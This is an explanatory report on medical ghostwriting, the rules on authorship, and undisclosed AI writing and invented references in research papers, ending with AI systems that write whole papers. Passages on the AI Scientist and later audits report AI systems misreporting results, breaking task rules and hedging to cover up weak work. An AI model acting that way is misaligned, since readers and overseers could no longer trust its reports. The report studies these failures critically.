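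This closes the loophole for a company statistician who wants to be an author. It changes nothing for hired writers, because only people who contributed to the research get the opportunity, and the ICMJE still classes writing as assistance. Matheson adds that people can decline the opportunity, and that companies have been known to limit how many of their deserving employees become authors.

The professional writers who debated with Gøtzsche in 2009 see acknowledged writers as a benefit to medicine, because they save investigators time and, knowing what a trial report should contain, can help them report results more completely. This is a good argument for hiring writers but a weak one for keeping them off the byline, since a writer skilled enough to improve a report has shaped its content. The argument also doesn't apply to unacknowledged writers.

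### Payments and settlements

Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, drug and device makers must report to the US government what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the reports. Such a register would have been useful against Merck, which paid academics for the articles they signed. It would have revealed less about Wyeth's authors, who apparently signed for the publication itself rather than a fee.

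Prosecutors have acted against ghostwriting mainly through the rules on marketing. In 2004 Pfizer pleaded guilty to charges that its Warner-Lambert unit had promoted the drug Neurontin for unapproved uses, and paid $430 million. Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry (2012), in *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, report that the lawsuit also accused the company of paying doctors to put their names on ghostwritten articles. The whistleblower received $24.6 million, which gives insiders a strong reason to come forward. But the offence was promoting a drug for unapproved uses, as it was in much of GSK's 2012 settlement over Paxil, so ghostwritten praise of a drug for its approved use would be much harder to punish this way.

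### Authors' access to the data

None of these reforms ensured that the people who signed a trial report had looked at its data. According to Matheson, in 2016 the ICMJE only advised authors to avoid agreements that limited their access to the data. From July 2018 it required trial reports to include a plan for sharing data, but it did not require anyone to share the data.

Under the ICMJE's stricter January 2026 rule, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Research agreements with sponsors should expressly provide for access, and editors may ask which authors had it and used it. If the journal had asked this about Study 329, it would have tested the paper's statement that all its authors had access to the data.

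The wording leaves room for evasion. A paper with 22 authors would comply if only one academic had access to the data, and the wording does not specify how long access must last. Matheson had wanted academic authors to have permanent access, so that they could reanalyse the data when someone challenged the article.

The ICMJE also cannot make journals apply its rules. In April 2025 it stopped keeping its list of journals that claimed to follow its recommendations, because many did not and it had no way to check. The figure of nearly 2,000 adopting journals is therefore weak evidence of what journals do in practice.

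Ignorance of the rules is probably a smaller problem. Schroter, Montagni and colleagues surveyed researchers who had submitted papers to *BMJ* journals in 2014, and 74% of the 3,859 who replied said they were "very familiar" with the ICMJE criteria. But only 31% of those invited took part, and researchers who care about authorship may have been more likely to do so.

### How common ghost authorship is

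Researchers have measured ghost authorship in such different ways that it is hard to tell how far the reforms reduced it. Flanagin and colleagues surveyed authors about their 1996 articles for *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* (1998), and Wislar's team later did the same for articles from 2008. Gøtzsche and colleagues compared trial protocols with the published reports instead of relying on authors' word. For *A portrait of commissioned literature* (2026), Bernisson assembled 29,911 commissioned papers and searched part of the collection for the names of writing firms.

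| Study | Material | Source of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* | 809 articles from 1996 | Authors' answers (69% replied) | 11% had ghost authors, 19% honorary authors |
| Wislar and colleagues | 630 articles from 2008 | Authors' answers (70% replied) | 8% had ghost authors, 18% honorary authors |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 company-initiated trials approved in 1994–95 | Protocols and published reports | 75% had ghost authors |
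| Bernisson | 4,784 papers listed by firms or in released company files | Names in acknowledgements | 18% acknowledged a firm |

Medicine did not change as sharply as the figures for ghost authorship, which differ because the studies sampled different kinds of papers. In rough order of the articles' dates, the first three figures are 11%, 75% and 8%. The 11% and 8% come from surveys of articles of all kinds, while the 75% comes from Gøtzsche and colleagues, who looked only at company trials. Bernisson started from papers that already had a link to a firm or a company's publication list, and 82% of them acknowledged no firm.

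Ghost authorship fell significantly between the two surveys, while honorary authorship barely changed. But even these surveys are not directly comparable, because only three of the six journals were the same. The survey of articles from 1996 included three smaller journals that published supplements, among them the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, which later published John Eden's article on progestins. Wislar's team surveyed *The Lancet*, *Nature Medicine* and *PLoS Medicine* instead, and the editors of *PLoS Medicine* were campaigning against ghostwriting. Some of the fall may come from the change of journals. Authors who hid a writer from their readers may also have hidden one when answering the survey, perhaps more often after the Vioxx papers made the practice notorious.

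The 75% figure mostly reflects unnamed statisticians. Gøtzsche and colleagues counted a trial if the article did not mention someone who wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the manuscript. They found 33 such trials, and in 31 the unmentioned people were statisticians. Five protocols named their author, in each case a company employee. None of the five was mentioned in the published article, even in the acknowledgements, although one protocol stated that its author would be on the byline.

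A missing statistician matters because whoever analyses the data has great influence over what the article can say. The figure rose to 91% when the team also counted people whom the articles thanked but did not list as authors. The study could not show how often a hired writer had drafted the report, since no protocol mentioned one. The trials also predate most of the reforms, so at best they provide a baseline.

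Bernisson's 18% is not a ghostwriting rate either. Most of the 29,911 papers were found by searching for acknowledgements of medical writing, so they cannot show how often writers go unacknowledged. The 18% is the share that acknowledged a firm (868 papers) among the other 4,784, nearly all of which came from the websites of writing firms and research contractors. But 1,609 of the 4,784 listed a firm in the byline, which is a more prominent form of disclosure. The Research Triangle Institute accounts for 1,117 of those.

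Between 48% and 66% of the papers named a firm in neither place, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Some of these papers may have thanked a writer without naming the writer's employer, and in others the firm may have done research rather than writing. Even so, many firms' websites seem to advertise work that readers of the articles would not know about.

The best sign of improvement comes from surveys of two professional writers' associations, in which the share of writers' contributions that went unacknowledged fell from 62% in 2005 to 42% in 2008. The Scholarly Kitchen presented these figures as rates of ghostwriting, but a commenter pointed out that that would be true only if professional writers worked on every article. Members of such associations are also likely to be the writers most committed to acknowledgement.

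Other surveys widen the range of estimates. *Ghostwriters in the scientific world* cites a 2014 review in which six surveys put possible ghostwriting at between 0.9% and 24.1%. There is less sign of progress on honorary authorship. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024) based the conclusion of *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* on a meta-analysis of surveys.

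### Suing guest authors for fraud

In 2011, Stern and Lemmens proposed suing guest authors because journals, universities and licensing bodies had not imposed effective penalties. They considered a guest author's signed declaration of authorship to be fraud, but a lawsuit also requires someone harmed by the fraud, and they proposed the journal's readers. If a $100 subscription pays for 100 articles and one has a false author, each subscriber has lost about a dollar.

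Subscribers could sue together under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a US law aimed at organised crime that allows triple damages. It requires at least two related offences within ten years, and fraud by post or email counts. A professor who signed two articles for the same drug might therefore meet that requirement. Subscribers would not need to show that they had believed the declaration themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that plaintiffs can sue if they were harmed by someone else's reliance on a false statement. In this case, that person could be the journal's editor.

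Stern and Lemmens suggest a claim of "fraud on the court" against the companies. The claim has a precedent. In 1926 Hartford, a glass-machinery company, was trying to patent a method of moulding glass, and the Patent Office was sceptical. Hartford's employees wrote an article praising the method and persuaded William Clarke, the president of a glass workers' union, to sign it. Hartford cited the published article and got the patent. It then sued a competitor, Hazel-Atlas, and won on appeal in a court that quoted the article. The article's true authorship emerged nine years later, when Hartford had to disclose its files in another case.

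In 1944 the Supreme Court threw out the judgment and the patent. Hartford had argued that the article's claims were true, and the court replied that "truth needs no disguise". On that reasoning, a drug company that cites its own ghostwritten article in court could lose the case even if the article is accurate. But the company would avoid that risk if its lawyers and expert witnesses did not rely on the article, and it could still use the article to sell the drug.

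Bosch and colleagues support both ideas but doubt that any law firm would bring the RICO claim. The theory is new, the work would be enormous, and a dollar per subscriber, even tripled, would be a small award. George Murgatroyd's lawsuit over Study 329 suggests they were right to worry. He had bought the article, much like the pay-per-view readers Stern and Lemmens had in mind, but a court ruled that he lacked standing. That ruling depended on the wording of a consumer law, so it does not settle whether a RICO claim would fail.

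Bosch and colleagues would rather have injured patients sue. (One of them, Esfandiari, worked for a law firm that represents such patients.) US courts can hold a person liable for carelessly giving false information that leads to physical harm, and a patient who is already suing the manufacturer could add the guest author at little extra cost. The patient would have to show that the prescribing doctor relied on the article, although it may be enough that the doctor heard its message from a colleague. Bosch and colleagues also point to the False Claims Act, under which a guest author might be liable as a conspirator if an article led the government to pay for unapproved uses of a drug.

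Patients' negligence suits would give academics a better incentive than subscribers' suits over false authorship. The threat of a negligence suit gives a professor a reason to examine the data before signing, which is what Bosch and colleagues hope for. But a professor could avoid a false-authorship suit by doing a little more of the writing, without correcting the paper's errors.

### What has happened to the authors

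In January 2012, Bosch and colleagues knew of no lawsuit against a guest author, though patients' lawyers had begun to name writing firms as defendants. Professional penalties were also rare. The World Association of Medical Editors advises journals to publish a notice about a ghostwritten article and alert the authors' institutions, and *PLoS Medicine* called for bans on future submissions. But in 2011, Stern and Lemmens found no sign that any university had publicly punished an author.

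Licensing bodies had investigated few allegations and imposed no serious sanctions. In one case that Stern and Lemmens cite, Britain's General Medical Council found that an academic's declaration of "full access" to research material was "untrue".

Universities may hesitate to act because the evidence about who did what may be unclear, the accused often bring in grants and prestige, and a strict ruling could implicate every department head who puts their name on the department's papers. Journals earn money from advertisements and reprints, and some publishers own writing firms. Bernisson found at least 119 papers that acknowledged one such firm, InScience Communications, in journals belonging to its parent company, Springer Nature.

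The rules also let each institution pass the problem on. The ICMJE says that deciding who qualifies as an author is not the role of editors, and it refers disputes that the authors cannot settle to the institution where they did the work. Critics of Study 329 appealed without success to both the journal and Brown University.

Of the papers in the Merck, Wyeth, Paxil and Monsanto cases, only the glyphosate review seems to have been retracted, and two of its three signatories had died by then. Bernisson also checked 229 papers from the publication lists of companies that included opioid makers and the tobacco company Philip Morris. Journals had not retracted any of them or attached an expression of concern, though some of the papers may be sound.

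## Undeclared AI text and invented references in research papers

ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added to the committee's recommendations in January 2026, treats AI systems much as the older rules treat hired writers. Authors may use AI but must disclose it and must not list it as an author. They should name the tool and explain what they used it for in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. They should also "carefully review and edit" the AI's output, make sure it contains no plagiarism and give full citations for quoted material. Under ICMJE's rules, hiding AI use may count as misconduct "in some circumstances".

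The committee does not define "carefully", so authors could say they had complied whether they skimmed a draft for tone or opened every cited paper. The AI section also does not specify which co-authors must review the draft, or when failing to disclose AI use counts as misconduct. Unlike the data-access rule from the same update, the AI section does not suggest that editors ask who did the checking.

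Most journals have rules of the same kind. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, a 2026 study, examined the author instructions of 100 leading journals in the field and found that 97 barred AI authors, 96 required disclosure and 93 allowed AI help with writing. The journals agreed less on what that help could include. AI-generated content was allowed by 77 and forbidden by 16, so an author can break one journal's rule by doing what another permits.

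### Estimating AI text from word counts

Some words, such as "delves", became much more common in papers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used 379 of these words to estimate how many authors had help from an AI system. They analysed 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers published between 2017 and 2025.

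One of the words is "these". Based on its use from 2018 to 2022, the researchers projected that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained it without AI, but 50% did. The difference of 17 percentage points is a minimum for the share of abstracts written with AI help. The true share is higher because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

A little algebra allows for this. Call the share of AI-assisted abstracts β, and suppose for the moment that every one of them contains "these". The observed 50% is then made up of all the AI-assisted abstracts and 33% of the rest:

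0.50 = β + 0.33 × (1 − β)

This gives β = 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. AI systems do not use the word every time, so the true share must be higher.

To get closer to the true share, the researchers counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. The resulting minimum is close to that share if nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one of the words. They tried sets of different sizes, discarded those that gave unstable results and kept the one with the highest minimum. In simulations with a known answer, the method was off by less than two percentage points. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI writing or editing.

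The estimate depends on the projection from 2018–2022, which becomes less reliable every year. Some people may pick up words typical of AI text by reading it, while others now avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are small, and surveys support their view. In a mid-2025 survey they cite, by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing.

The 89% is a share of papers, not of text, so it includes papers in which an AI system only polished one paragraph. Much of this use is probably help with English, since the estimate for 2025 was 72% in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% in countries where most are. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the researchers found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

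Estimating how much text is AI-generated is harder. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the vocabulary of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 with that of AI-generated text. Results from this kind of method depend on the model and prompts used to generate the comparison text. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two teams that used it on the same computer science abstracts and got estimates of 35% and 18%. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) put AI-generated content in computer science at 28.2% for review papers from 2025 and 18.9% for other papers. Reviews need no new data, so they are probably easier to leave to a chatbot.

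None of these figures can show that an individual author used AI. A third of abstracts would contain "these" without any AI, so finding it in one abstract is almost no evidence of AI use. He and Bu (2025) used a related method in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, and they likewise warn that their estimates apply only to groups of papers and may count formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI-written.

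### How few authors declare it

He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them, about 0.1%, declared AI help with the writing in their methods or acknowledgements. The rate reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers in that quarter showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that declared it.

The true gap may be smaller, because a search of methods and acknowledgements would miss some declarations. Some journals ask for them in a separate section before the references, and others in the cover letter or submission form. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog post, summarises two research letters with higher figures. Between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use when they submitted manuscripts to the *JAMA* and *BMJ* groups of journals. At the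 *JAMA* journals, the most commonly disclosed use was correcting or refining language. Even 5.7% is far below the 70% who admitted to AI help in Wiley's survey.

Journal policies on AI seem to have made little difference so far. By January 2025, about 70% of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined had a policy, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. AI text increased about as fast in those journals as in the others, but disclosure rules do not require authors to use less AI. Declarations are a better test, and they seem to have been no more common in journals with a policy. Those journals published two-thirds of the 76 papers that declared AI use, which is roughly their share of the journals examined. However, 76 papers are too few to settle the matter, and some of the policies may have been very new.

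### Chatbot phrases left in print

Sometimes there is evidence of undeclared AI use in a particular paper. Glynn, who studies the problem, runs Academ-AI, a collection of papers in which authors appear to have pasted in a chatbot's words without reading them. An analysis of the first 768 suspected cases found them in journals, conference proceedings and textbooks, including those of highly respected publishers. They were more common in journals with higher citation scores and higher author fees, which should be able to afford better checks.

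A case report on a four-month-old surgical patient included a chatbot's apology: "I don't have access to real-time information or patient-specific data". Dozens of other papers contained "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, which had been copied along with the answer. In one of these, a 2024 article in *PLOS ONE* about teaching methods, the label appeared in the reference list. This led to a check of all 76 references, and 18 of them appeared not to exist. The journal retracted the article, but the references might have gone unchecked if the label had been deleted before publication.

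The Academ-AI collection cannot show how common undeclared AI text is, because it catches only the most careless authors. A quick proofread removes a chatbot's apology but leaves any false claims in place. When the collection held about 500 examples, publishers had corrected or retracted only 15 of the papers, a few of them without notifying readers.

### References to papers that do not exist

AI systems can invent references with plausible titles and sometimes the names of real researchers. Citing a paper implies that the author has consulted it, so an invented reference is direct evidence that no author checked that source and that no reviewer or editor caught the omission.

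Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such references among 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers. Their program worked in stages:

1. It extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases of academic work, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. An AI model removed items that were probably not academic, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched.
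3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
4. It looked up those titles on Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if it found a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

A reference that failed every stage could still be real. People misquoted titles and cited obscure reports long before ChatGPT, and the checking program makes mistakes too. The team therefore measured the share of unmatched references before AI systems came into wide use and counted only the increase since then. The table gives its estimates for August 2025.

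| Archive | Papers examined | References invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives received about 146,932 invented references in 2025. This estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate, which seems reasonable because the share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, and fields and papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more invented references.

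In other ways the count is probably too low. Step 4 accepts an invented title once several papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such titles on Google Scholar, so an author who quickly searches for a doubtful reference may find it listed there. The method also cannot detect a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for, or one cited under the wrong author's name, as in the glyphosate editorial.

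Another team, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, counted affected papers instead of references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the team audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 2,828 cited a non-existent paper in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues' figures are much higher. The share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by at least two percentage points, or one paper in 50, in each of their archives. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences and may have left out many doubtful cases. The true rate is uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024.

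Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase in unmatched references came from papers in which only a small share of the references were unmatched, so a few fraudsters could not account for it. The pattern suggests that many authors accept an AI system's suggestions without checking each one. Invented references were more common in papers by single authors, small teams and people who had published less. Experienced researchers may be quicker to notice an unfamiliar title in their own field, and a larger team has more people who might check the references.

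The team tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals. After peer review and editing, 85.3% of the invented references remained. Reviewers do not normally look up every reference, but someone with a search engine could check most of a list in an hour.

Even specialists in AI missed invented references. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) reports that an analysis of papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, found 100 non-existent references. *machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, counts at least 53 papers with one or more.

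The main argument for punishing an invented reference with more than a correction is that readers cannot tell from the paper which other parts were done carefully. The rest of the paper may be sound, since someone may have run careful experiments and then let a chatbot write the summary of earlier research.

### Penalties at arXiv, conferences and journals

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced the best-known penalty in May 2026. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check an AI system's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover comments. Research Information quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, speaking about the policy: "this means we can't trust anything in the paper". Authors face a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their work before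 they can post it.

In practice arXiv may be more lenient. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that it asks for peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases" and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. It generally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would let the group identify and punish whoever posted the paper. For ordinary papers, joint responsibility gives every co-author a reason to check the references.

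Enforcing the ban will be difficult. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts commend the ban but warn that arXiv may be unable to police it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, before the ban, 78.8% of the non-existent references in submissions got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The moderators' workload has since grown; Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media in October that submissions had doubled in two years and that arXiv had begun to limit them.

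The organisers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted, because the papers cited non-existent work. Software flagged the references and human experts confirmed each one. The organisers applied the rule "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so they did not have to prove that anyone had used AI. ICLR, a machine learning conference, holds authors responsible for invented references too, but for 2026 it also rejects papers that use AI extensively without disclosing it.

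The organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used a commercial AI detector to check the text of submissions. They decided to reject 178 of them, 18.4% of the total, and to request evidence of "substantial human engagement" for another 123. They ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives. This is still riskier than ACL's approach, because anyone can confirm that a reference does not exist, whereas an author whose paper is wrongly flagged has to prove how they wrote it.

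Journals can correct or retract papers, but the few corrections in Academ-AI suggest that they seldom do so over undeclared AI text.

### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suggest that many authors do not know the rules or cannot tell how much AI use they have to declare. This is plausible for small edits. An opinion article in Times Higher Education points out that Microsoft Word and Grammarly now include AI writing tools, so a researcher may use one without thinking of it as a separate step. In an interview with The Scientist, however, Glynn called failure to disclose "a lie" and urged publishers to stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear limits. A stricter rule would remove one excuse, but if nearly every paper then carried the same declaration, readers would learn little from it.

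Some writers also conceal their use of AI out of fear. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) cites one study in which writers hid it because they expected readers to judge them, and another which found that disclosing AI help can affect how good readers think the writing is. Fang and Lee hypothesise that the decision also depends on the chance of detection, the penalty for concealment and how often other people disclose, but they have not yet tested how the factors work together. Most of these factors favour silence in research papers, where readers can rarely spot careful use of AI, journals rarely punish concealment, and hardly anyone else discloses.

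Writers may also not think an AI system deserves credit. In experiments by Draxler and colleagues, people did not feel that AI-generated text was really theirs, yet still declared themselves its authors. The researchers named this the "AI ghostwriter effect" in 2024. Fang and Lee report from this and other research that writers are far less likely to credit an AI system than a human collaborator.

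The ghostwriter effect suggests that whether people feel they wrote a text does not reliably predict whether they will declare help with it. The experiments did not involve scientists subject to a journal's rules, who have more to lose from a false declaration. But unlike hiding a human writer's help, hiding a chatbot's help denies no colleague credit and leaves no writer's invoice that could be found in a lawsuit.

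### The case against relying on declarations

Binkyte and colleagues argue against relying on declarations. Authors write their own, usually in broad terms, and nobody verifies them. A declaration such as "An LLM was used for language editing" does not show how the AI system shaped the paper, and it may bring the author under suspicion. That suspicion would probably fall hardest on researchers who write in a second language, many of whom use AI to translate or correct their English. Someone who pasted in a whole AI-written section without reading it can avoid suspicion by declaring nothing.

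Even a full declaration of AI use can reveal little about how the text was checked. For *Artificial intelligence ethics*, an editorial in the medical journal *BJGP Open*, Burch and Dambha-Miller (2026) had ChatGPT write the opening paragraph to show how plausible it would sound. They named the version, printed the prompt and said that they agreed with the result. The paragraph cites a source for its claim that 69% of researchers in a survey had tried generative AI. The editors may well have checked that source, but they do not say so in the declaration. They themselves want authors to describe every use of AI in detail, with human verification at each stage, because otherwise oversight becomes "largely symbolic".

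Binkyte and colleagues propose that authors keep their prompts, the AI system's output and a record of their own edits, so that others can inspect how they used it. These records would help an investigator much more than a one-line acknowledgement. But the sample record also includes the sentence "All interpretations, claims, and references were verified by the authors", which readers would still have to take on trust.

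Declarations are still useful. Editors can use them to decide which papers need closer checking, and an author who has claimed to check every reference is easier to hold to account than one who said nothing. But journals should not punish authors more heavily for declaring AI use than for concealing it. ACL's rule avoids that problem because it does not penalize authors who used AI and then checked that every cited paper exists.

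## Research papers produced almost wholly by AI systems

An author who asks a chatbot to draft an introduction usually still knows how the experiments went. Some AI systems now choose the question, run the experiments and write the paper, so the person who signs it may have contributed only a final review. The ICMJE's rules bar AI systems from being listed as authors and require human authors to do more than review, so some of these papers may have no eligible author.

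### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The best-documented of these systems is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with academics in Britain and Canada. It studies machine learning, where most experiments consist of running code, so it needs no laboratory. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe the steps:

1. Given a broad topic, the system generates research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It searches a database of academic papers and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.
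2. It writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code fails, it tries to repair it. If the code works, it tries variations, and an AI model picks the most promising result to build on.
3. It writes the paper from its notes and charts, and searches the database again for work to cite. A model that can interpret images checks the charts and captions.
4. Another AI system, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished paper.

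Producing a paper this way takes between a few hours and about 15 hours. An earlier version of the system, which started from code that people had written, cost roughly $10 to $15 per paper.

### What people selected

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop that welcomed reports of failed ideas. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and a university ethics board had approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

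In Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team wrote that people "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers to submit. The later account by Yamada and colleagues shows how much picking there was. At each stage, people kept one candidate for each paper:

| Subject of the paper | Ideas | Attempts at the experiments | Drafts |
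|---|---|---|---|
| Combining familiar elements in new ways | 25 (shared with the next paper) | 8 | 24 |
| Training on wrongly labelled data | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The team rejected ideas that did not suit the workshop or seemed too hard for the system. It also rejected experiments whose code failed or did not test the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations or missing figures. For the paper on pests, people also found datasets and changed the instructions to steer the system towards practical subjects. They did not edit any of the three papers.

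Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have written the same three papers, along with many others, even if no one had filtered its drafts. That supports their claim that the AI system did the writing. But the reviewers saw only three of 37 drafts, so their scores don't show how they would have rated the system's typical output. The filtering also took expertise, and a less careful user could easily have picked whichever draft read best.

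### Peer review and the errors it missed

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference.

The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the best paper. However, the team had decided in advance to withdraw all three because researchers had not yet agreed on whether to publish such work. The organisers therefore never made a final assessment, and Sakana AI acknowledged that they could still have rejected the paper.

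The paper was about whether a neural network can learn to combine familiar elements in new ways, such as solving an unfamiliar sum using operations it has already practised. The AI Scientist added a penalty during training to encourage this and reported that it did not help.

When the team members checked the paper and its code, they found that the paper credited the LSTM, a common type of network, to a 2016 book instead of its inventors' 1997 paper. A much more serious problem was that the code had generated the training and test examples at random without removing duplicates, so about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. A network can get repeated examples right by remembering them, which makes them useless for testing whether it can handle new ones.

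In the criticisms that Yamada and colleagues report, no reviewer mentioned the overlap. The reviewers asked for a better explanation of the idea and for tests on other tasks and types of network, which are sensible requests to make after reading only the paper.

The reviews also suggest that the text misled at least one reviewer. The penalty acted on the numbers that represent each input before the network processes it. The reviewer who gave the 7 was fairly confident, but described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, its running memory of what it has read. The team had criticised the paper's wording because it could lead readers to make this mistake. Another reviewer recommended acceptance but gave a confidence rating that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

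Good reviews are therefore weak evidence for a signatory who has not looked at the code. In this case, people did look at the code and published what they found. That is substantive oversight, although it came after they had chosen the paper.

Handing the check to another AI system would not have solved the problem. On papers from 2025, the Automated Reviewer matched ICLR's decisions about as well as one human committee's decisions match another's (66% in both cases, giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight). But it would have accepted 52% of the papers ICLR rejected. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, a second human committee accepted only 17% of the papers the first had rejected. The two conferences received different papers, so the comparison is rough, but the Automated Reviewer seems much too lenient to screen out bad papers. It also reads only the finished manuscript, so it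 could not have detected the duplicates in the code.

The earlier version of the AI Scientist made errors that a careful reader could catch. In one paper it reported a "3.3% improvement" when the error measure had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. It also named the wrong computer hardware, having no way of knowing which hardware had been used. Yamada and colleagues suggest treating the system's papers as hints for researchers to follow up, and advise against taking them at face value.

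In March 2026, *Nature* published the team's paper about the AI Scientist. Sakana AI called the publication a "substantial milestone". Humans wrote the paper and can answer questions about it. The workshop paper remains withdrawn, although the team has made it available with comments on its faults.

### Two papers judged by experts on the question

Peer reviewers are often busy and may know little about a paper's exact subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people who had spent months on the same problem to grade AI-written papers. They gave AI agents the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have looked up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed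 the results.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, describes the two tasks, which were to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely and to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agents, which used the model Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments, wrote respectable literature reviews and caught their own fabrications. The original authors still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

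The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. According to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, after testing them on poor or artificial data. AI reviewers available to the agents raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, although they had the time and money to try something else. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI models unspent.

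The caveats are a particular problem for anyone who signs such a paper, because readers usually take them as a sign that an author has thought hard about the study's weaknesses. Someone who checked these papers sentence by sentence might have found few false statements. To see what was wrong, they would have needed to know which experiments the agents should have tried.

This study offers some evidence that a signatory needs real knowledge of the research question. It doesn't show that fluent writing fools experts, since the experts were not fooled and, as Huxiu reports, the papers were also poorly written and formatted. The evidence is limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models or better instructions might also produce stronger work.

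### Auditing code and checking proofs

AI systems do much better when success has a clear measure. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that beat the best published human results on 86 of 107 research problems. The system's papers also scored above the average accepted paper at leading conferences, though the reviewers were AI systems.

Nam and colleagues audited the papers against the underlying files. They reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, looked for solutions that broke the rules of the task, checked that all 1,814 references existed and compared each method description with the code. An audit like this would probably have caught several of the AI Scientist's mistakes. *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper about a competing system, reports that a similar audit flagged 10 of 15 AI Scientist papers for breaking the rules of their tasks. The researchers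 had heavily adapted the AI Scientist for those tasks, so some of the failures may not be typical.

Rerunning code confirms that it produces the reported number, but not that the number measures what the paper claims. The AI Scientist's faulty test could have produced the same score every time. Somebody has to decide that training and test examples must not overlap before a program can check for overlap.

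People or AI systems can write mathematical theorems and proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, no matter who or what wrote it.

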